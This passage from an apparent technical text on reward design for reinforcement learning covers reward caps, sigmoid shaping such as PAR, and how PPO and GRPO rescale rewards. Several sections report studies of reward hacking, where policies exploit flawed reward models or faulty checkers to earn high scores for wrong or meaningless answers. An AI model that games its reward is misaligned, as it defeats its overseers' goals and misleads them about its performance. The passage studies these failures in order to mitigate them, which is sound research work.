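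If the agent is indifferent to risk and has enough money, the principal can sell the project to the agent, who then keeps all the returns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an AI system a reward that reflects everything its owner values. For example, a system that labels photographs on a social network could also receive rewards for advertising revenue and penalties for bad publicity. A policy doesn't need money for this arrangement, but the designer still has to turn those wider goals into a reward.

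A designer may also limit the range of rewards to keep training from pushing the policy too far from the starting model. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out the best rewards between 0 and a maximum $B$ when there is also a KL penalty. The best scheme gives $B$ to every response whose value to the user is above the resulting policy's average, and 0 to every response below it.

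In their example, a model gives a politically biased response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the biased response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training with those values as rewards raises the neutral share to 23%, while training with rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. The second scheme is all-or-nothing, unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear one, but the two results apply to different settings. Here the policy produces one response and receives one reward, so it can't adjust its effort as a running total approaches the cutoff.

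Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version that steers a model's choice of words without retraining it. With one steering method, it scored an average of 3.40, against 3.26 with the original rewards and 3.29 with a simple cap. With another, the scores were 3.37, 3.10 and 2.96 respectively. The reward model that guided the steering also produced these scores, so they may partly reflect its errors. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the new responses as equal or better about two thirds of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often they were better rather than tied.

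### Bonuses that workers can lose

Some employers pay a bonus in advance and take it back if the worker misses a target. The final pay is the same as with an ordinary bonus, but a loss-averse worker should try harder to keep money than to earn it. In *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, Ferraro and Tracy (2022) combined the results of earlier experiments and found an average productivity gain of 0.16 standard deviations. The gain was 0.33 in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments. The laboratory results showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

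Ferraro and Tracy also ran a new laboratory experiment with an improved design and estimated a gain of 0.12 standard deviations. Most workers preferred the ordinary bonus, and they could detect the gain only among the 20% of workers who preferred the advance payment.

Paying bonuses in advance seems to have backfired at car dealerships. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 dealerships to receive sales bonuses either before or after the sales period. In an earlier version, Pierce and colleagues reported that dealers paid in advance sold 5% fewer vehicles, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months. In the later version, they describe the estimates as somewhat imprecise but still find strong signs of harm. Their explanation is that fear of losing the bonus can lead dealers to spend too much on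 avoiding risk and to divide their effort badly between tasks.

None of this is a reason to reward a policy in advance. Without discounting, giving it 10 at the start and taking 10 back after a failure produces a return of 10 for success and 0 for failure, the same as giving it 10 only for success. With discounting, timing can matter if the policy affects how long the episode lasts. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking back 10 lowers the return by 5.9 after five steps but by only 1.2 after 20. Rewarding in advance therefore encourages the policy to delay a failure, while an ordinary bonus encourages it to succeed sooner.

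### Whether AI systems respond to contracts

Researchers disagree about whether to model AI systems as economic agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that AI systems arguably lack the self-interest that incentive contracts rely on. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers it reasonable to model them as maximising payment minus cost, but acknowledges that this partly treats AI agents and the companies that provide them as the same thing. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a prompt as a contract that the model implicitly accepts or rejects.

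This disagreement matters more for payments offered to a trained model than for rewards in training. A training reward changes the policy through the update, which doesn't require the model to want the reward or agree to it. An offer of payment in a prompt changes behaviour only if the model already responds to such offers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how strongly an agent's behaviour changes with the contract, instead of assuming that the agent will respond optimally.

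*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tested straight-line contracts on an agent that had already learned to respond to them. On mathematics problems, the agent could choose between language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A learning program played the principal, tried 21 possible payment shares over 3,000 episodes, and settled on a share close to the one the theory predicted. This supports the formula for agents trained on such payments, but provides little evidence of how an ordinary language model would respond.

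Work contracts also rely on unwritten rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid a fixed amount for each box carried across a room. The worker walks around a vase in the way because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. For a robot trained with the same reward per box, nothing in the reward discourages breaking the vase. A language model may have learned from human text to avoid such damage, but training will tend to weaken that habit if the reward counts only boxes and the shortest route goes through the vase.

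## Capping or flattening large rewards

Many training systems cap rewards, or pass them through a curve that flattens out, so that a very high score earns little more than a high one. This keeps updates from becoming too large. It can also reduce reward hacking when the score comes from a learned reward model, because the highest scores are often the least reliable. But a cap shrinks some gaps between rewards more than others, so it can change which policy is best.

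### Clipped scores in Atari games

In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play many Atari video games with the same settings. These games use very different scoring scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. A step size that suits one game may be too large or too small for another, so the researchers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

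Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that when rewards are clipped, the program learns to maximize how often it receives rewards, not how large they are. Suppose one strategy earns +10 every ten steps and another earns +1 every two steps. The first is better, averaging 1.0 per step against 0.5. Clipping rewards at 1 lowers the first strategy's average to 0.1 and leaves the second's at 0.5, so the second now scores higher.

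Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a version that rescaled its learning targets during training instead of clipping rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping gave a ghost worth at least 100 points the same reward as a pellet worth 25. The unclipped program learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the unclipped program went straight for a mothership that brings many points and opens the next level, while the clipped one shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute this partly to discounting, which limited both programs to optimizing reward over roughly the next dozen seconds.

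The unclipped version, which rescaled its targets, did at least as well as the clipped version on 32 of 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 100, its average advantage was 34 points but its median advantage was 0.4, so a few games account for most of the gain. Removing the clip without rescaling the targets would have been impractical, because typical gradient sizes then differed between games by a factor of more than a million.

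Clipping affects penalties too. If a correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −9, the break-even confidence for answering is 90%. If the training code then clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the −9 becomes −1 and the break-even confidence falls to 50%. A designer who checked only the reward settings would miss this change because the clipping happens in the training code.

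### Two curves for scores from a reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the response. But in a 2023 study described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger one. The same thing happened when they picked the highest-scoring of several samples without training the policy.

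Selecting responses with high scores also selects for errors that inflate scores. Suppose a good response deserves a 3 and scores 3, while a meaningless one deserves a 0 but scores 8. Flattening the reward curve above 3 still leaves the meaningless response ahead, but by very little, so training pushes the policy toward it less strongly.

Researchers have proposed two such curves. Both use a centred score $x$, which is the response's score minus a reference score, such as the score of a response from the starting model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of the sigmoid, $\log\sigma(x)$.

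| Centred score | Hard cap at 2 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

Under the sigmoid, raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, from 2 to 4 adds 0.10, and from 4 to 6 adds 0.016. The sigmoid is also flat at the bottom, so very bad responses all earn nearly the same reward. The log-sigmoid is flat only at the top, and well below the reference it is almost a straight line.

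Developers usually fit reward models so that the sigmoid of the difference between two scores is the probability that a person prefers one response over the other. A PAR reward of 0.88 therefore means the model predicts that a person would prefer the response over the reference 88% of the time.

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from the goal that the trained policy should produce what the starting model would produce if it gave only good responses, meaning ones a person would prefer to the reference. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is its reward. When $\beta=1$, setting $u$ to the logarithm of the probability that the response is good makes $e^{u/\beta}$ equal to that probability. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training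 on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by about 1.01.

Neither curve works well without the reference score. A reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't change the best policy with raw scores, but with a curve it determines whether a prompt's responses fall on the steep part or the flat part. Wang and colleagues found that without centring, the log-sigmoid did worse than raw scores, and that centring without the log-sigmoid changed nothing. Fu and colleagues found that one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

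### How well the curves prevent reward hacking

Fu and colleagues base PAR on the principles that rewards should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. The bound is meant to help PPO, which trains a separate network, the critic, to predict returns, because very large rewards make that prediction unstable. The researchers prove that the variance of the return can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if each step's reward stays between −1 and 1. With their discount factor of 0.999, though, that limit is 1 million, which is too loose to explain much. A more informative limit is that the variance of a single reward between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25.

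The argument for flattening large rewards is that high scores are less trustworthy. The reward model's predicted preferences tracked those of a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, up to a probability of about 0.8, but less closely above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of 1.4. Under PAR, raising the score beyond that point can add at most 0.2 to the reward.

They tested each principle by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Lowering the ceiling on the raw reward reduced reward hacking, which supports bounding the reward. To test the shape, they tried a curve that starts slowly, then rises and levels off abruptly. This curve led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

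They also compared PAR with seven other methods. After training for one pass through the data, they used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the results on two public sets of prompts. The win rates below are against the starting model and are corrected for response length. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Method | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
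| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Separate quality from length in the reward model | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Penalise large values when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the spread | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescale to between 0 and 1 using the running range | 67.0% | 4.88 |
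| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed even though it also limits the reward, probably because its limits moved, unlike a fixed ceiling. As the policy's scores rose, so did the running mean, and the cap rose with it.

Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 did almost as well as PAR, although it is linear and doesn't flatten large rewards. It makes rewards smaller, which has the same effect as a heavier KL penalty when the penalty is fixed. PAR's sigmoid also shrinks the gaps between rewards, to at most a quarter of their size. Some of PAR's advantage over raw scores may therefore come from the size of its rewards rather than their shape. The shape does seem to matter in longer training. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell for simple rescaling and for the averaged reward models, but stayed high for PAR.

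Results on other models vary. On a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under PPO with raw scores, while PAR stayed stable. For Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR made little difference. Two of the paper's authors judged 200 responses from PAR-trained versions of Gemma2-2B and preferred them to the reference 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic to stabilise. Llama3.1-8B's final win rate was about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference data without a reward, reached about 74%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%.

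GRPO may also undo some of the flattening when it divides by the spread of the group's scores. If half of a group has a centred score of 4 and the other half has 6, the advantages are −1 and +1 with or without the sigmoid. The sigmoid changes the advantages only when the group has at least three different scores. With scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, it cuts the gap between the top two advantages from 0.89 to 0.08.

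Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used PAR with GRPO as a baseline in *GEOALIGN*. On dialogue, where a reward model gave the scores, PAR raised the average result from 0.835 to 0.849 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.867 to 0.876 for Qwen3-4B. On mathematics, where answers were marked right or wrong, it changed accuracy from 39.8% to 39.3% for the smaller model and from 54.8% to 55.0% for the larger. When there are only two reward values, GRPO's division by the spread of rewards cancels PAR's sigmoid, so the small changes on mathematics are probably chance.

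Wang and colleagues report better results for the log-sigmoid than Fu and colleagues do. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, and the log-sigmoid beat raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate judges. It also reduced known shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. The two teams used different models and data, and Wang and colleagues tried a range of KL penalties. The choice of reference probably doesn't explain the gap, because both teams set the helpfulness reference so that only about 15% of the starting model's responses would beat it. It's too early to say which curve is better in general.

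### A cap compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty also limits reward hacking. Fu and colleagues found that raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had much the same effect as lowering the reward ceiling. But a KL penalty penalizes every change from the starting model, including improvements, while a cap affects only high scores.

Suppose ordinary responses score 0, and the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nonsense response that the reward model scores at 20. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy produces the nonsense 99.8% of the time, because the score of 20 multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The designer can reduce this to about 0.015% either by capping the reward at 5 or by raising the KL weight to 4. A genuine improvement worth 3 points still becomes 20 times as likely relative to an ordinary response under the cap, but only 2.1 times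 as likely under the heavier KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that limits on policy updates can significantly reduce reward hacking but also restrict what the policy can learn.

In this example, the cap works because the nonsense is rare and its score is extreme. If the starting model produced it 10% of the time, its share would rise to 94% under either limit. A cap also can't separate a wrong answer from a right one if the checker accepts both. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), more than half of the answers that a faulty checker accepted were already wrong before GRPO training began. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

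A cap also does nothing to keep the policy close to the starting model once its responses reach the maximum reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reshaping the reward alone can't withstand very aggressive optimisation, and recommends combining it with limits on how far the policy moves.

### Caps on rewards that are added together

When a designer sums several rewards, a cap can change which of them matters most. Suppose one response scores 8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 4 and 3. The totals are 9 and 7, so the more helpful response wins. If each score has a cap of 3, the totals become 4 and 6, and the safer response wins. If a cap of 6 applies to the total instead, the two responses tie.

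Wang and colleagues use this effect deliberately. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The two responses' raw scores add up to the same total, because strength in one quality makes up for weakness in the other. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second. The first response is therefore 1.8 times as likely as the second after training, if both were equally likely before. This calculation assumes that judgements of the two qualities are independent.

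The reference scores then serve as the weights. If a response scores 2 on both helpfulness and safety, and the reference is 0 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, a small gain in safety is worth about four times as much as the same gain in helpfulness. Lowering the reference for one quality shifts training toward the other.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues transform reward scores using a curve from economics that is steep for low scores and nearly flat for high ones. They report that models trained with it were more helpful and less harmful than models trained on a weighted average of the scores.

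### What flattening costs

If the reward model is right about the best responses, a cap discards useful information. Under the sigmoid, an improvement from 4 to 6 adds only about 1/25 as much reward as one from 0 to 2, so it is much harder to distinguish from noise. Above a hard cap, further improvement adds no reward, so training does not encourage it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version of the policy reached during training. PAR mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

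The sigmoid also weakens learning when rewards are very low. If a policy's responses improve from −6 to −4, its reward after the sigmoid rises by only 0.016, the same as for an improvement from 4 to 6. This is another reason to take the reference from the starting model, since the policy's responses then begin near the steepest part of the curve.

When a reward scheme includes abstention, flattening also changes the break-even confidence, above which answering beats abstaining. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −9 for a wrong answer, and a reference of 0, the sigmoid lowers it from 90% to 68% because it shrinks the penalty much more than the reward. The log-sigmoid raises it to 96% because it shrinks the reward but leaves most of the penalty intact. For similar reasons, a curve that flattens at the top can make a policy avoid gambles. Applying the sigmoid or log-sigmoid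 to carefully chosen rewards is likely to undo the designer's choice.

### Rewards that pay nothing below a line

A threshold flattens the reward at the bottom. Any result below the threshold earns 0, so a near miss earns the same reward as a complete failure. This can stop a policy from learning or ruin one that has already learned.

Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in a simulated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The rival always bids 5. If winning is worth 10, a bid of 5.1 earns 4.9 and a bid of 4.9 earns nothing. The best bid is just above 5, so as the policy learns to bid less, it moves closer to the point where its reward drops to zero.

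An update that goes slightly too far can then be hard to reverse. Suppose the policy's bids vary around an average with a standard deviation of 0.5. It wins 98% of auctions at an average of 6, 2% at 4, and about one in 30,000 at 3. Training used 250 bids per update, so at an average of 3, fewer than 1% of updates would include a win. If every return is zero, a policy gradient without a baseline makes no update. A baseline helps while the policy still wins sometimes, but once every bid loses, the updates no longer move the policy consistently back toward winning bids.

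Kumar and colleagues observed this collapse in two policy gradient methods. The first was an actor-critic method, which uses a critic's value estimates in its updates. At one step size, performance in all three runs improved substantially and then dropped to nearly zero for the rest of training. The second was REINFORCE, a simpler method that uses the sampled returns directly. For REINFORCE, limiting the length of each update prevented the collapse in every setting they tried. Changing the policy network so that its outputs respond more smoothly also helped.

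These changes did not always keep the actor-critic method from collapsing. Near the collapse in one run, a losing bid was actually worth about 10, because later auctions could still bring a profit, and a bid just above the winning threshold was worth about 15. The critic estimated these values at about 0 and −5. Because it ranked the losing bid higher, the updates pushed the policy toward losing bids, and smaller updates would only have slowed the collapse.

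The study used tiny networks, ran each setting only three times, and did not test PPO. But a designer can look for the same danger in any reward where the best result lies next to a flat region. One remedy is to make the flat region slope gently up toward the best result. In a single auction, a penalty of 0.1 for each unit by which a bid falls short of 5 would leave the best bid just above 5, while giving the policy a reason to raise a losing bid.

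## Checking how training code rescales and recentres rewards

A designer who raises a penalty from 1 to 9 may find that training hardly changes. Before updating the policy, most training code subtracts an average from the rewards or advantages and divides by a measure of their spread. Depending on where the code does this, it can cancel the designer's change, weaken it, or unintentionally shift the balance between outcomes.

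### Why reward size matters to a neural network

Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the best policy, but it can change how training goes. In plain gradient ascent, it has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 10. Many systems use Adam, an optimiser that removes most of this effect by dividing each parameter's update by a running estimate of its usual size.

Adam can't remove a factor that applies to only one part of the objective. If the code divides the rewards by 10 but leaves an entropy bonus or a KL penalty alone, that term counts for ten times as much relative to the rewards, and the best policy changes.

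Value networks, which predict returns, are especially sensitive to reward scale. A new network usually predicts values close to zero, so returns in the thousands produce large errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the returns, while updates to the lower layers grow with their square. This is because a lower layer's update is the prediction error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both scale with the returns. If the policy and the value estimate share a network, multiplying rewards by 10 multiplies the policy's part of the loss by 10 but the squared prediction error by 100, so training may shape the shared layers mainly to predict returns.

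In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured how rescaling rewards affects deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a network to predict the value of each action and moves the policy towards actions with higher predictions. Researchers who used DDPG often multiplied all rewards by 0.1 because it improved their results. Henderson and colleagues tried a range of factors on simulated robots and found large effects that differed between tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the policy failed to learn with factors below 0.01. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, changed the effect of a given factor. Since the task was the same, this suggests that the problem lay in the networks and their training.

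### Reward scaling in PPO

The standard PPO code from OpenAI also rescales rewards, although the paper that introduced PPO contains little or nothing about this. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The code keeps a rolling discounted sum of rewards and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum. It also clips rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. It does not subtract the mean reward. Subtracting a constant at every step can change the best policy when episodes can end early.

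In this code, multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation that the code divides them by, so the change has no lasting effect. This divisor changes as the policy improves, so a reward of 1 may count for more at one stage of training than at another. The divisor also determines which rewards the code clips. With a lower limit of −10, a reward of −9 is not clipped when the divisor is 1, but a divisor of 0.5 turns it into −18, which the code clips to −10.

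Engstrom and colleagues trained two simulated walking robots with every combination of four such coding details. Three of the four, including reward scaling, significantly affected the results. In their tests, such details affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older method PPO was meant to improve on.

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that simply multiplying rewards by a single constant worked as well as the rolling calculation on simulated robots. On three tasks, Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, scaling more than doubled the average reward. They hypothesize that scaling helps by bringing rewards to the same scale as a new value network's predictions. If they are right, a designer can get much of the benefit by choosing sensible reward magnitudes from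 the start.

In the largest of these studies, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Normalising the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The researchers were not sure why, and recommend testing normalisation on each task.

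### PopArt and return-based scaling

Van Hasselt and colleagues' remedy for large returns, which they tested on Atari games, is called PopArt. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns and trains the value network to predict $(G-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of the return $G$. Changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would normally change every prediction, including correct ones. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights $w$ and offset $b$ at the same moment:

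$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose the network predicts a return of 20 while $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and new data move them to 50 and 10. After the adjustment, the network's output is −3, which still stands for a return of $10\times(-3)+50=20$. PopArt also updates the statistics before it trains on a new return, which limits the effect of a sudden large return. If each new return has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size.

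Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, leave the rewards and predictions in their original units and divide only the prediction errors. Their divisor is $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}(R)+\operatorname{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

$R$ is the reward at each step, and $G$ is the return from that step onward. The discount factor $\gamma$ varies because the researchers treat it as zero on the last step of an episode.

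The second term covers cases where the spread of the rewards is misleading. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 on each of 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. The rewards have no spread, so dividing by their standard deviation would mean dividing by zero. But the value network has to learn the returns, which range from 1 at the last step to 63 at the first. Schaul and colleagues' formula gives a divisor of about 4.1.

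Without scaling, average losses across 57 Atari games ranged from below 0.01 to above 10,000. Return-based scaling brought them into a narrow band. It improved performance most when one network had to predict several returns with different reward scales or discount factors.

As of 2026, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists normalising advantages over each batch as a common detail of PPO, and recommends normalising rewards where appropriate in continuous control, such as robotics. GRPO trains language models without a value network, which removes the worst of the scale problem. But GRPO also rescales in its own way, which has a larger effect on the designer's choice of rewards.

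### What GRPO does to the reward values

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This is called standardising. Some variants subtract the mean but skip the division.

In a group with two correct and six wrong answers, rewards of 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages, and so do 10 and −10. With only two reward values, the advantages depend on the share of correct answers $\hat p$ and on nothing else:

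$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

A designer who makes the penalty harsher in such a scheme has changed nothing.

With three outcomes, the reward values matter again, but not always as the designer expects. The following table is for a group with two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers.

| Rewards for correct, abstaining, wrong | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
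|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| +1, 0, −9 | +0.90 | +0.68 | −1.29 |
| +1, +0.8, −1 | +0.90 | +0.68 | −1.29 |

Making the penalty nine times as large moves the advantage of wrong answers only from −1.12 to −1.29, which is the limit for this group however large the penalty. Meanwhile, a correct answer's lead over an abstention shrinks from 1.28 to 0.22, about a sixth of what it was. Under GRPO, a large penalty therefore reduces the difference between correct answers and abstentions more than it increases the punishment for errors, which gives the model less reason to learn to answer.

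The last two rows are identical because the two schemes differ only in scale and zero point, and standardising removes both differences. Both schemes have a break-even confidence of 90%.

Rescaling can also change the break-even confidence. When a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one attempt, a correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the penalty. In groups like this, the average update favours attempting whenever the model is right more than 50% of the time, although the rewards as written set the threshold at 90%. The size of the penalty has some of its intended effect only when correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers appear in the same group.

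A designer can check all this in a few minutes by passing made-up rewards to the function that computes advantages and printing the result. The group in the table is a good test because it shows whether a larger penalty has any effect, and on which outcome.

The position of the KL penalty also needs checking. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardising, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the penalty a tenth as important relative to them. If the code adds the penalty to the loss afterwards, the multiplication has no effect, because standardising cancels it. The balance between reward and penalty then depends on how many answers in the group are correct. With four correct answers out of eight, rewards of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the difference between right and wrong answers. With one correct answer, the division roughly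 triples the difference, so the KL penalty counts for less.

### Groups with equal or nearly equal rewards

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group produces no update. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so code typically adds a tiny number to the denominator.) With eight answers per group, the rewards are all equal less than 1% of the time for a question the model gets right half the time, 43% of the time at a success rate of 10%, and 92% at 1%. They are also all equal when the model abstains eight times, whatever the reward for abstaining.

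Nearly equal rewards cause the opposite problem, because dividing by their standard deviation magnifies small differences. If a reward model gives four responses a score of 0.500 and the other four 0.501, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A difference that may be noise then affects the update as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this, but makes the update depend on the scale of the rewards again.

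PPO code usually standardises advantages over a whole batch, which contains many prompts or situations. The batch shares one divisor, so a prompt whose responses differ only slightly in reward still contributes little to the update. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that standardising over small batches had little effect. Hsu and colleagues found that standardising helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They interpret standardising as an automatic change in step size, because the spread of the advantages fell quickly during training on some tasks and rose slowly on others.

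In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) show why some control over scale is still useful. They multiplied the advantages by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 on two Atari games. Performance barely changed when they limited the size of the advantages, but without that limit, a factor of 100 or more made the policy much worse. They also point out that standardised advantages do not shrink as a policy approaches the best one, so they lower the step size over time to let training settle. Likewise, in GRPO, when a model that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in a group of eight, that mistake still has an advantage of −2.65.

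### Adding several rewards together

Many designers combine rewards, for example for correctness, format and length. It matters whether the code adds them before or after standardising.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a brief one earns 0.1. Half of a group's responses are correct but long, and the other half are wrong but brief. If the code adds the rewards before standardising, the totals are 1 and 0.1, and the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the brief ones. If it standardises each reward separately, correctness contributes +1 and −1, brevity contributes −1 and +1, and every response has an advantage of zero, because standardising removed the tenfold difference between the rewards. Applying the weights of 1 and 0.1 after standardising restores most of the gap between the two halves, with advantages of +0.9 for the correct responses and −0.9 for the brief ones.

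Standardising can also remove the effect of a penalty's size. Some training code lets the designer write one function that gives +1 for a correct answer and another that gives −9 for a wrong one. If the code standardises these separately and then adds them, the group with two correct answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers has advantages of +2.51, +0.20 and −1.87. A penalty of 1 or 100 would give the same figures. Abstaining now lies 47% of the way from a wrong answer to a correct one, so the confidence needed to justify answering in that group is about 47% instead of the intended 90%.

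Adding the rewards first also has a drawback, because the reward with the largest spread dominates the sum. If correctness varies between 0 and 1 while a length score varies between 0 and 50, the group's advantages mostly reflect length. The designer has to scale the rewards so that a difference of 1 matters equally in each.

### Is the group average biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a response with its own group misjudges responses to hard and easy prompts. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. A group of eight responses produces an update only if it contains both right and wrong answers. At least one of the eight must then be right, so the group's average is at least 12.5%, well above the true 5%. Because this baseline is too high, correct answers get too little credit. On easy questions the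 baseline is too low, and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

With a success rate of 10% and no division by the spread, in groups with mixed results a correct answer has an average advantage of +0.79 instead of the ideal +0.90, and a wrong answer has −0.17 instead of −0.10.

This is less damaging than it sounds. Yang and colleagues restrict the result to mixed groups and note that the group average is unbiased over all groups. Groups with equal rewards contribute advantages of zero, and counting them brings the average for wrong answers to −0.0875. Both figures are then seven eighths of the ideal. This small, uniform shrinkage comes from including each response in its own baseline, and a slightly larger step size would offset it.

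Dividing by the standard deviation distorts advantages in a way that a larger step size can't fix. The ideal standardised advantage for a correct answer at a 10% success rate is 3.0, but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. The division also gives very hard and very easy questions extra weight, so training in effect maximises a nonlinear function of the success rate instead of the rate itself.

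Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's recent success rate and gives hard prompts more weight. They report consistent improvements on five sets of mathematics problems. The gains may come from the extra weight on hard prompts, whether or not there was a bias to remove.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

A baseline doesn't bias training, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. In full, for any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it from the reward changes the expected gradient by

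$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]
= b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}
= b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)
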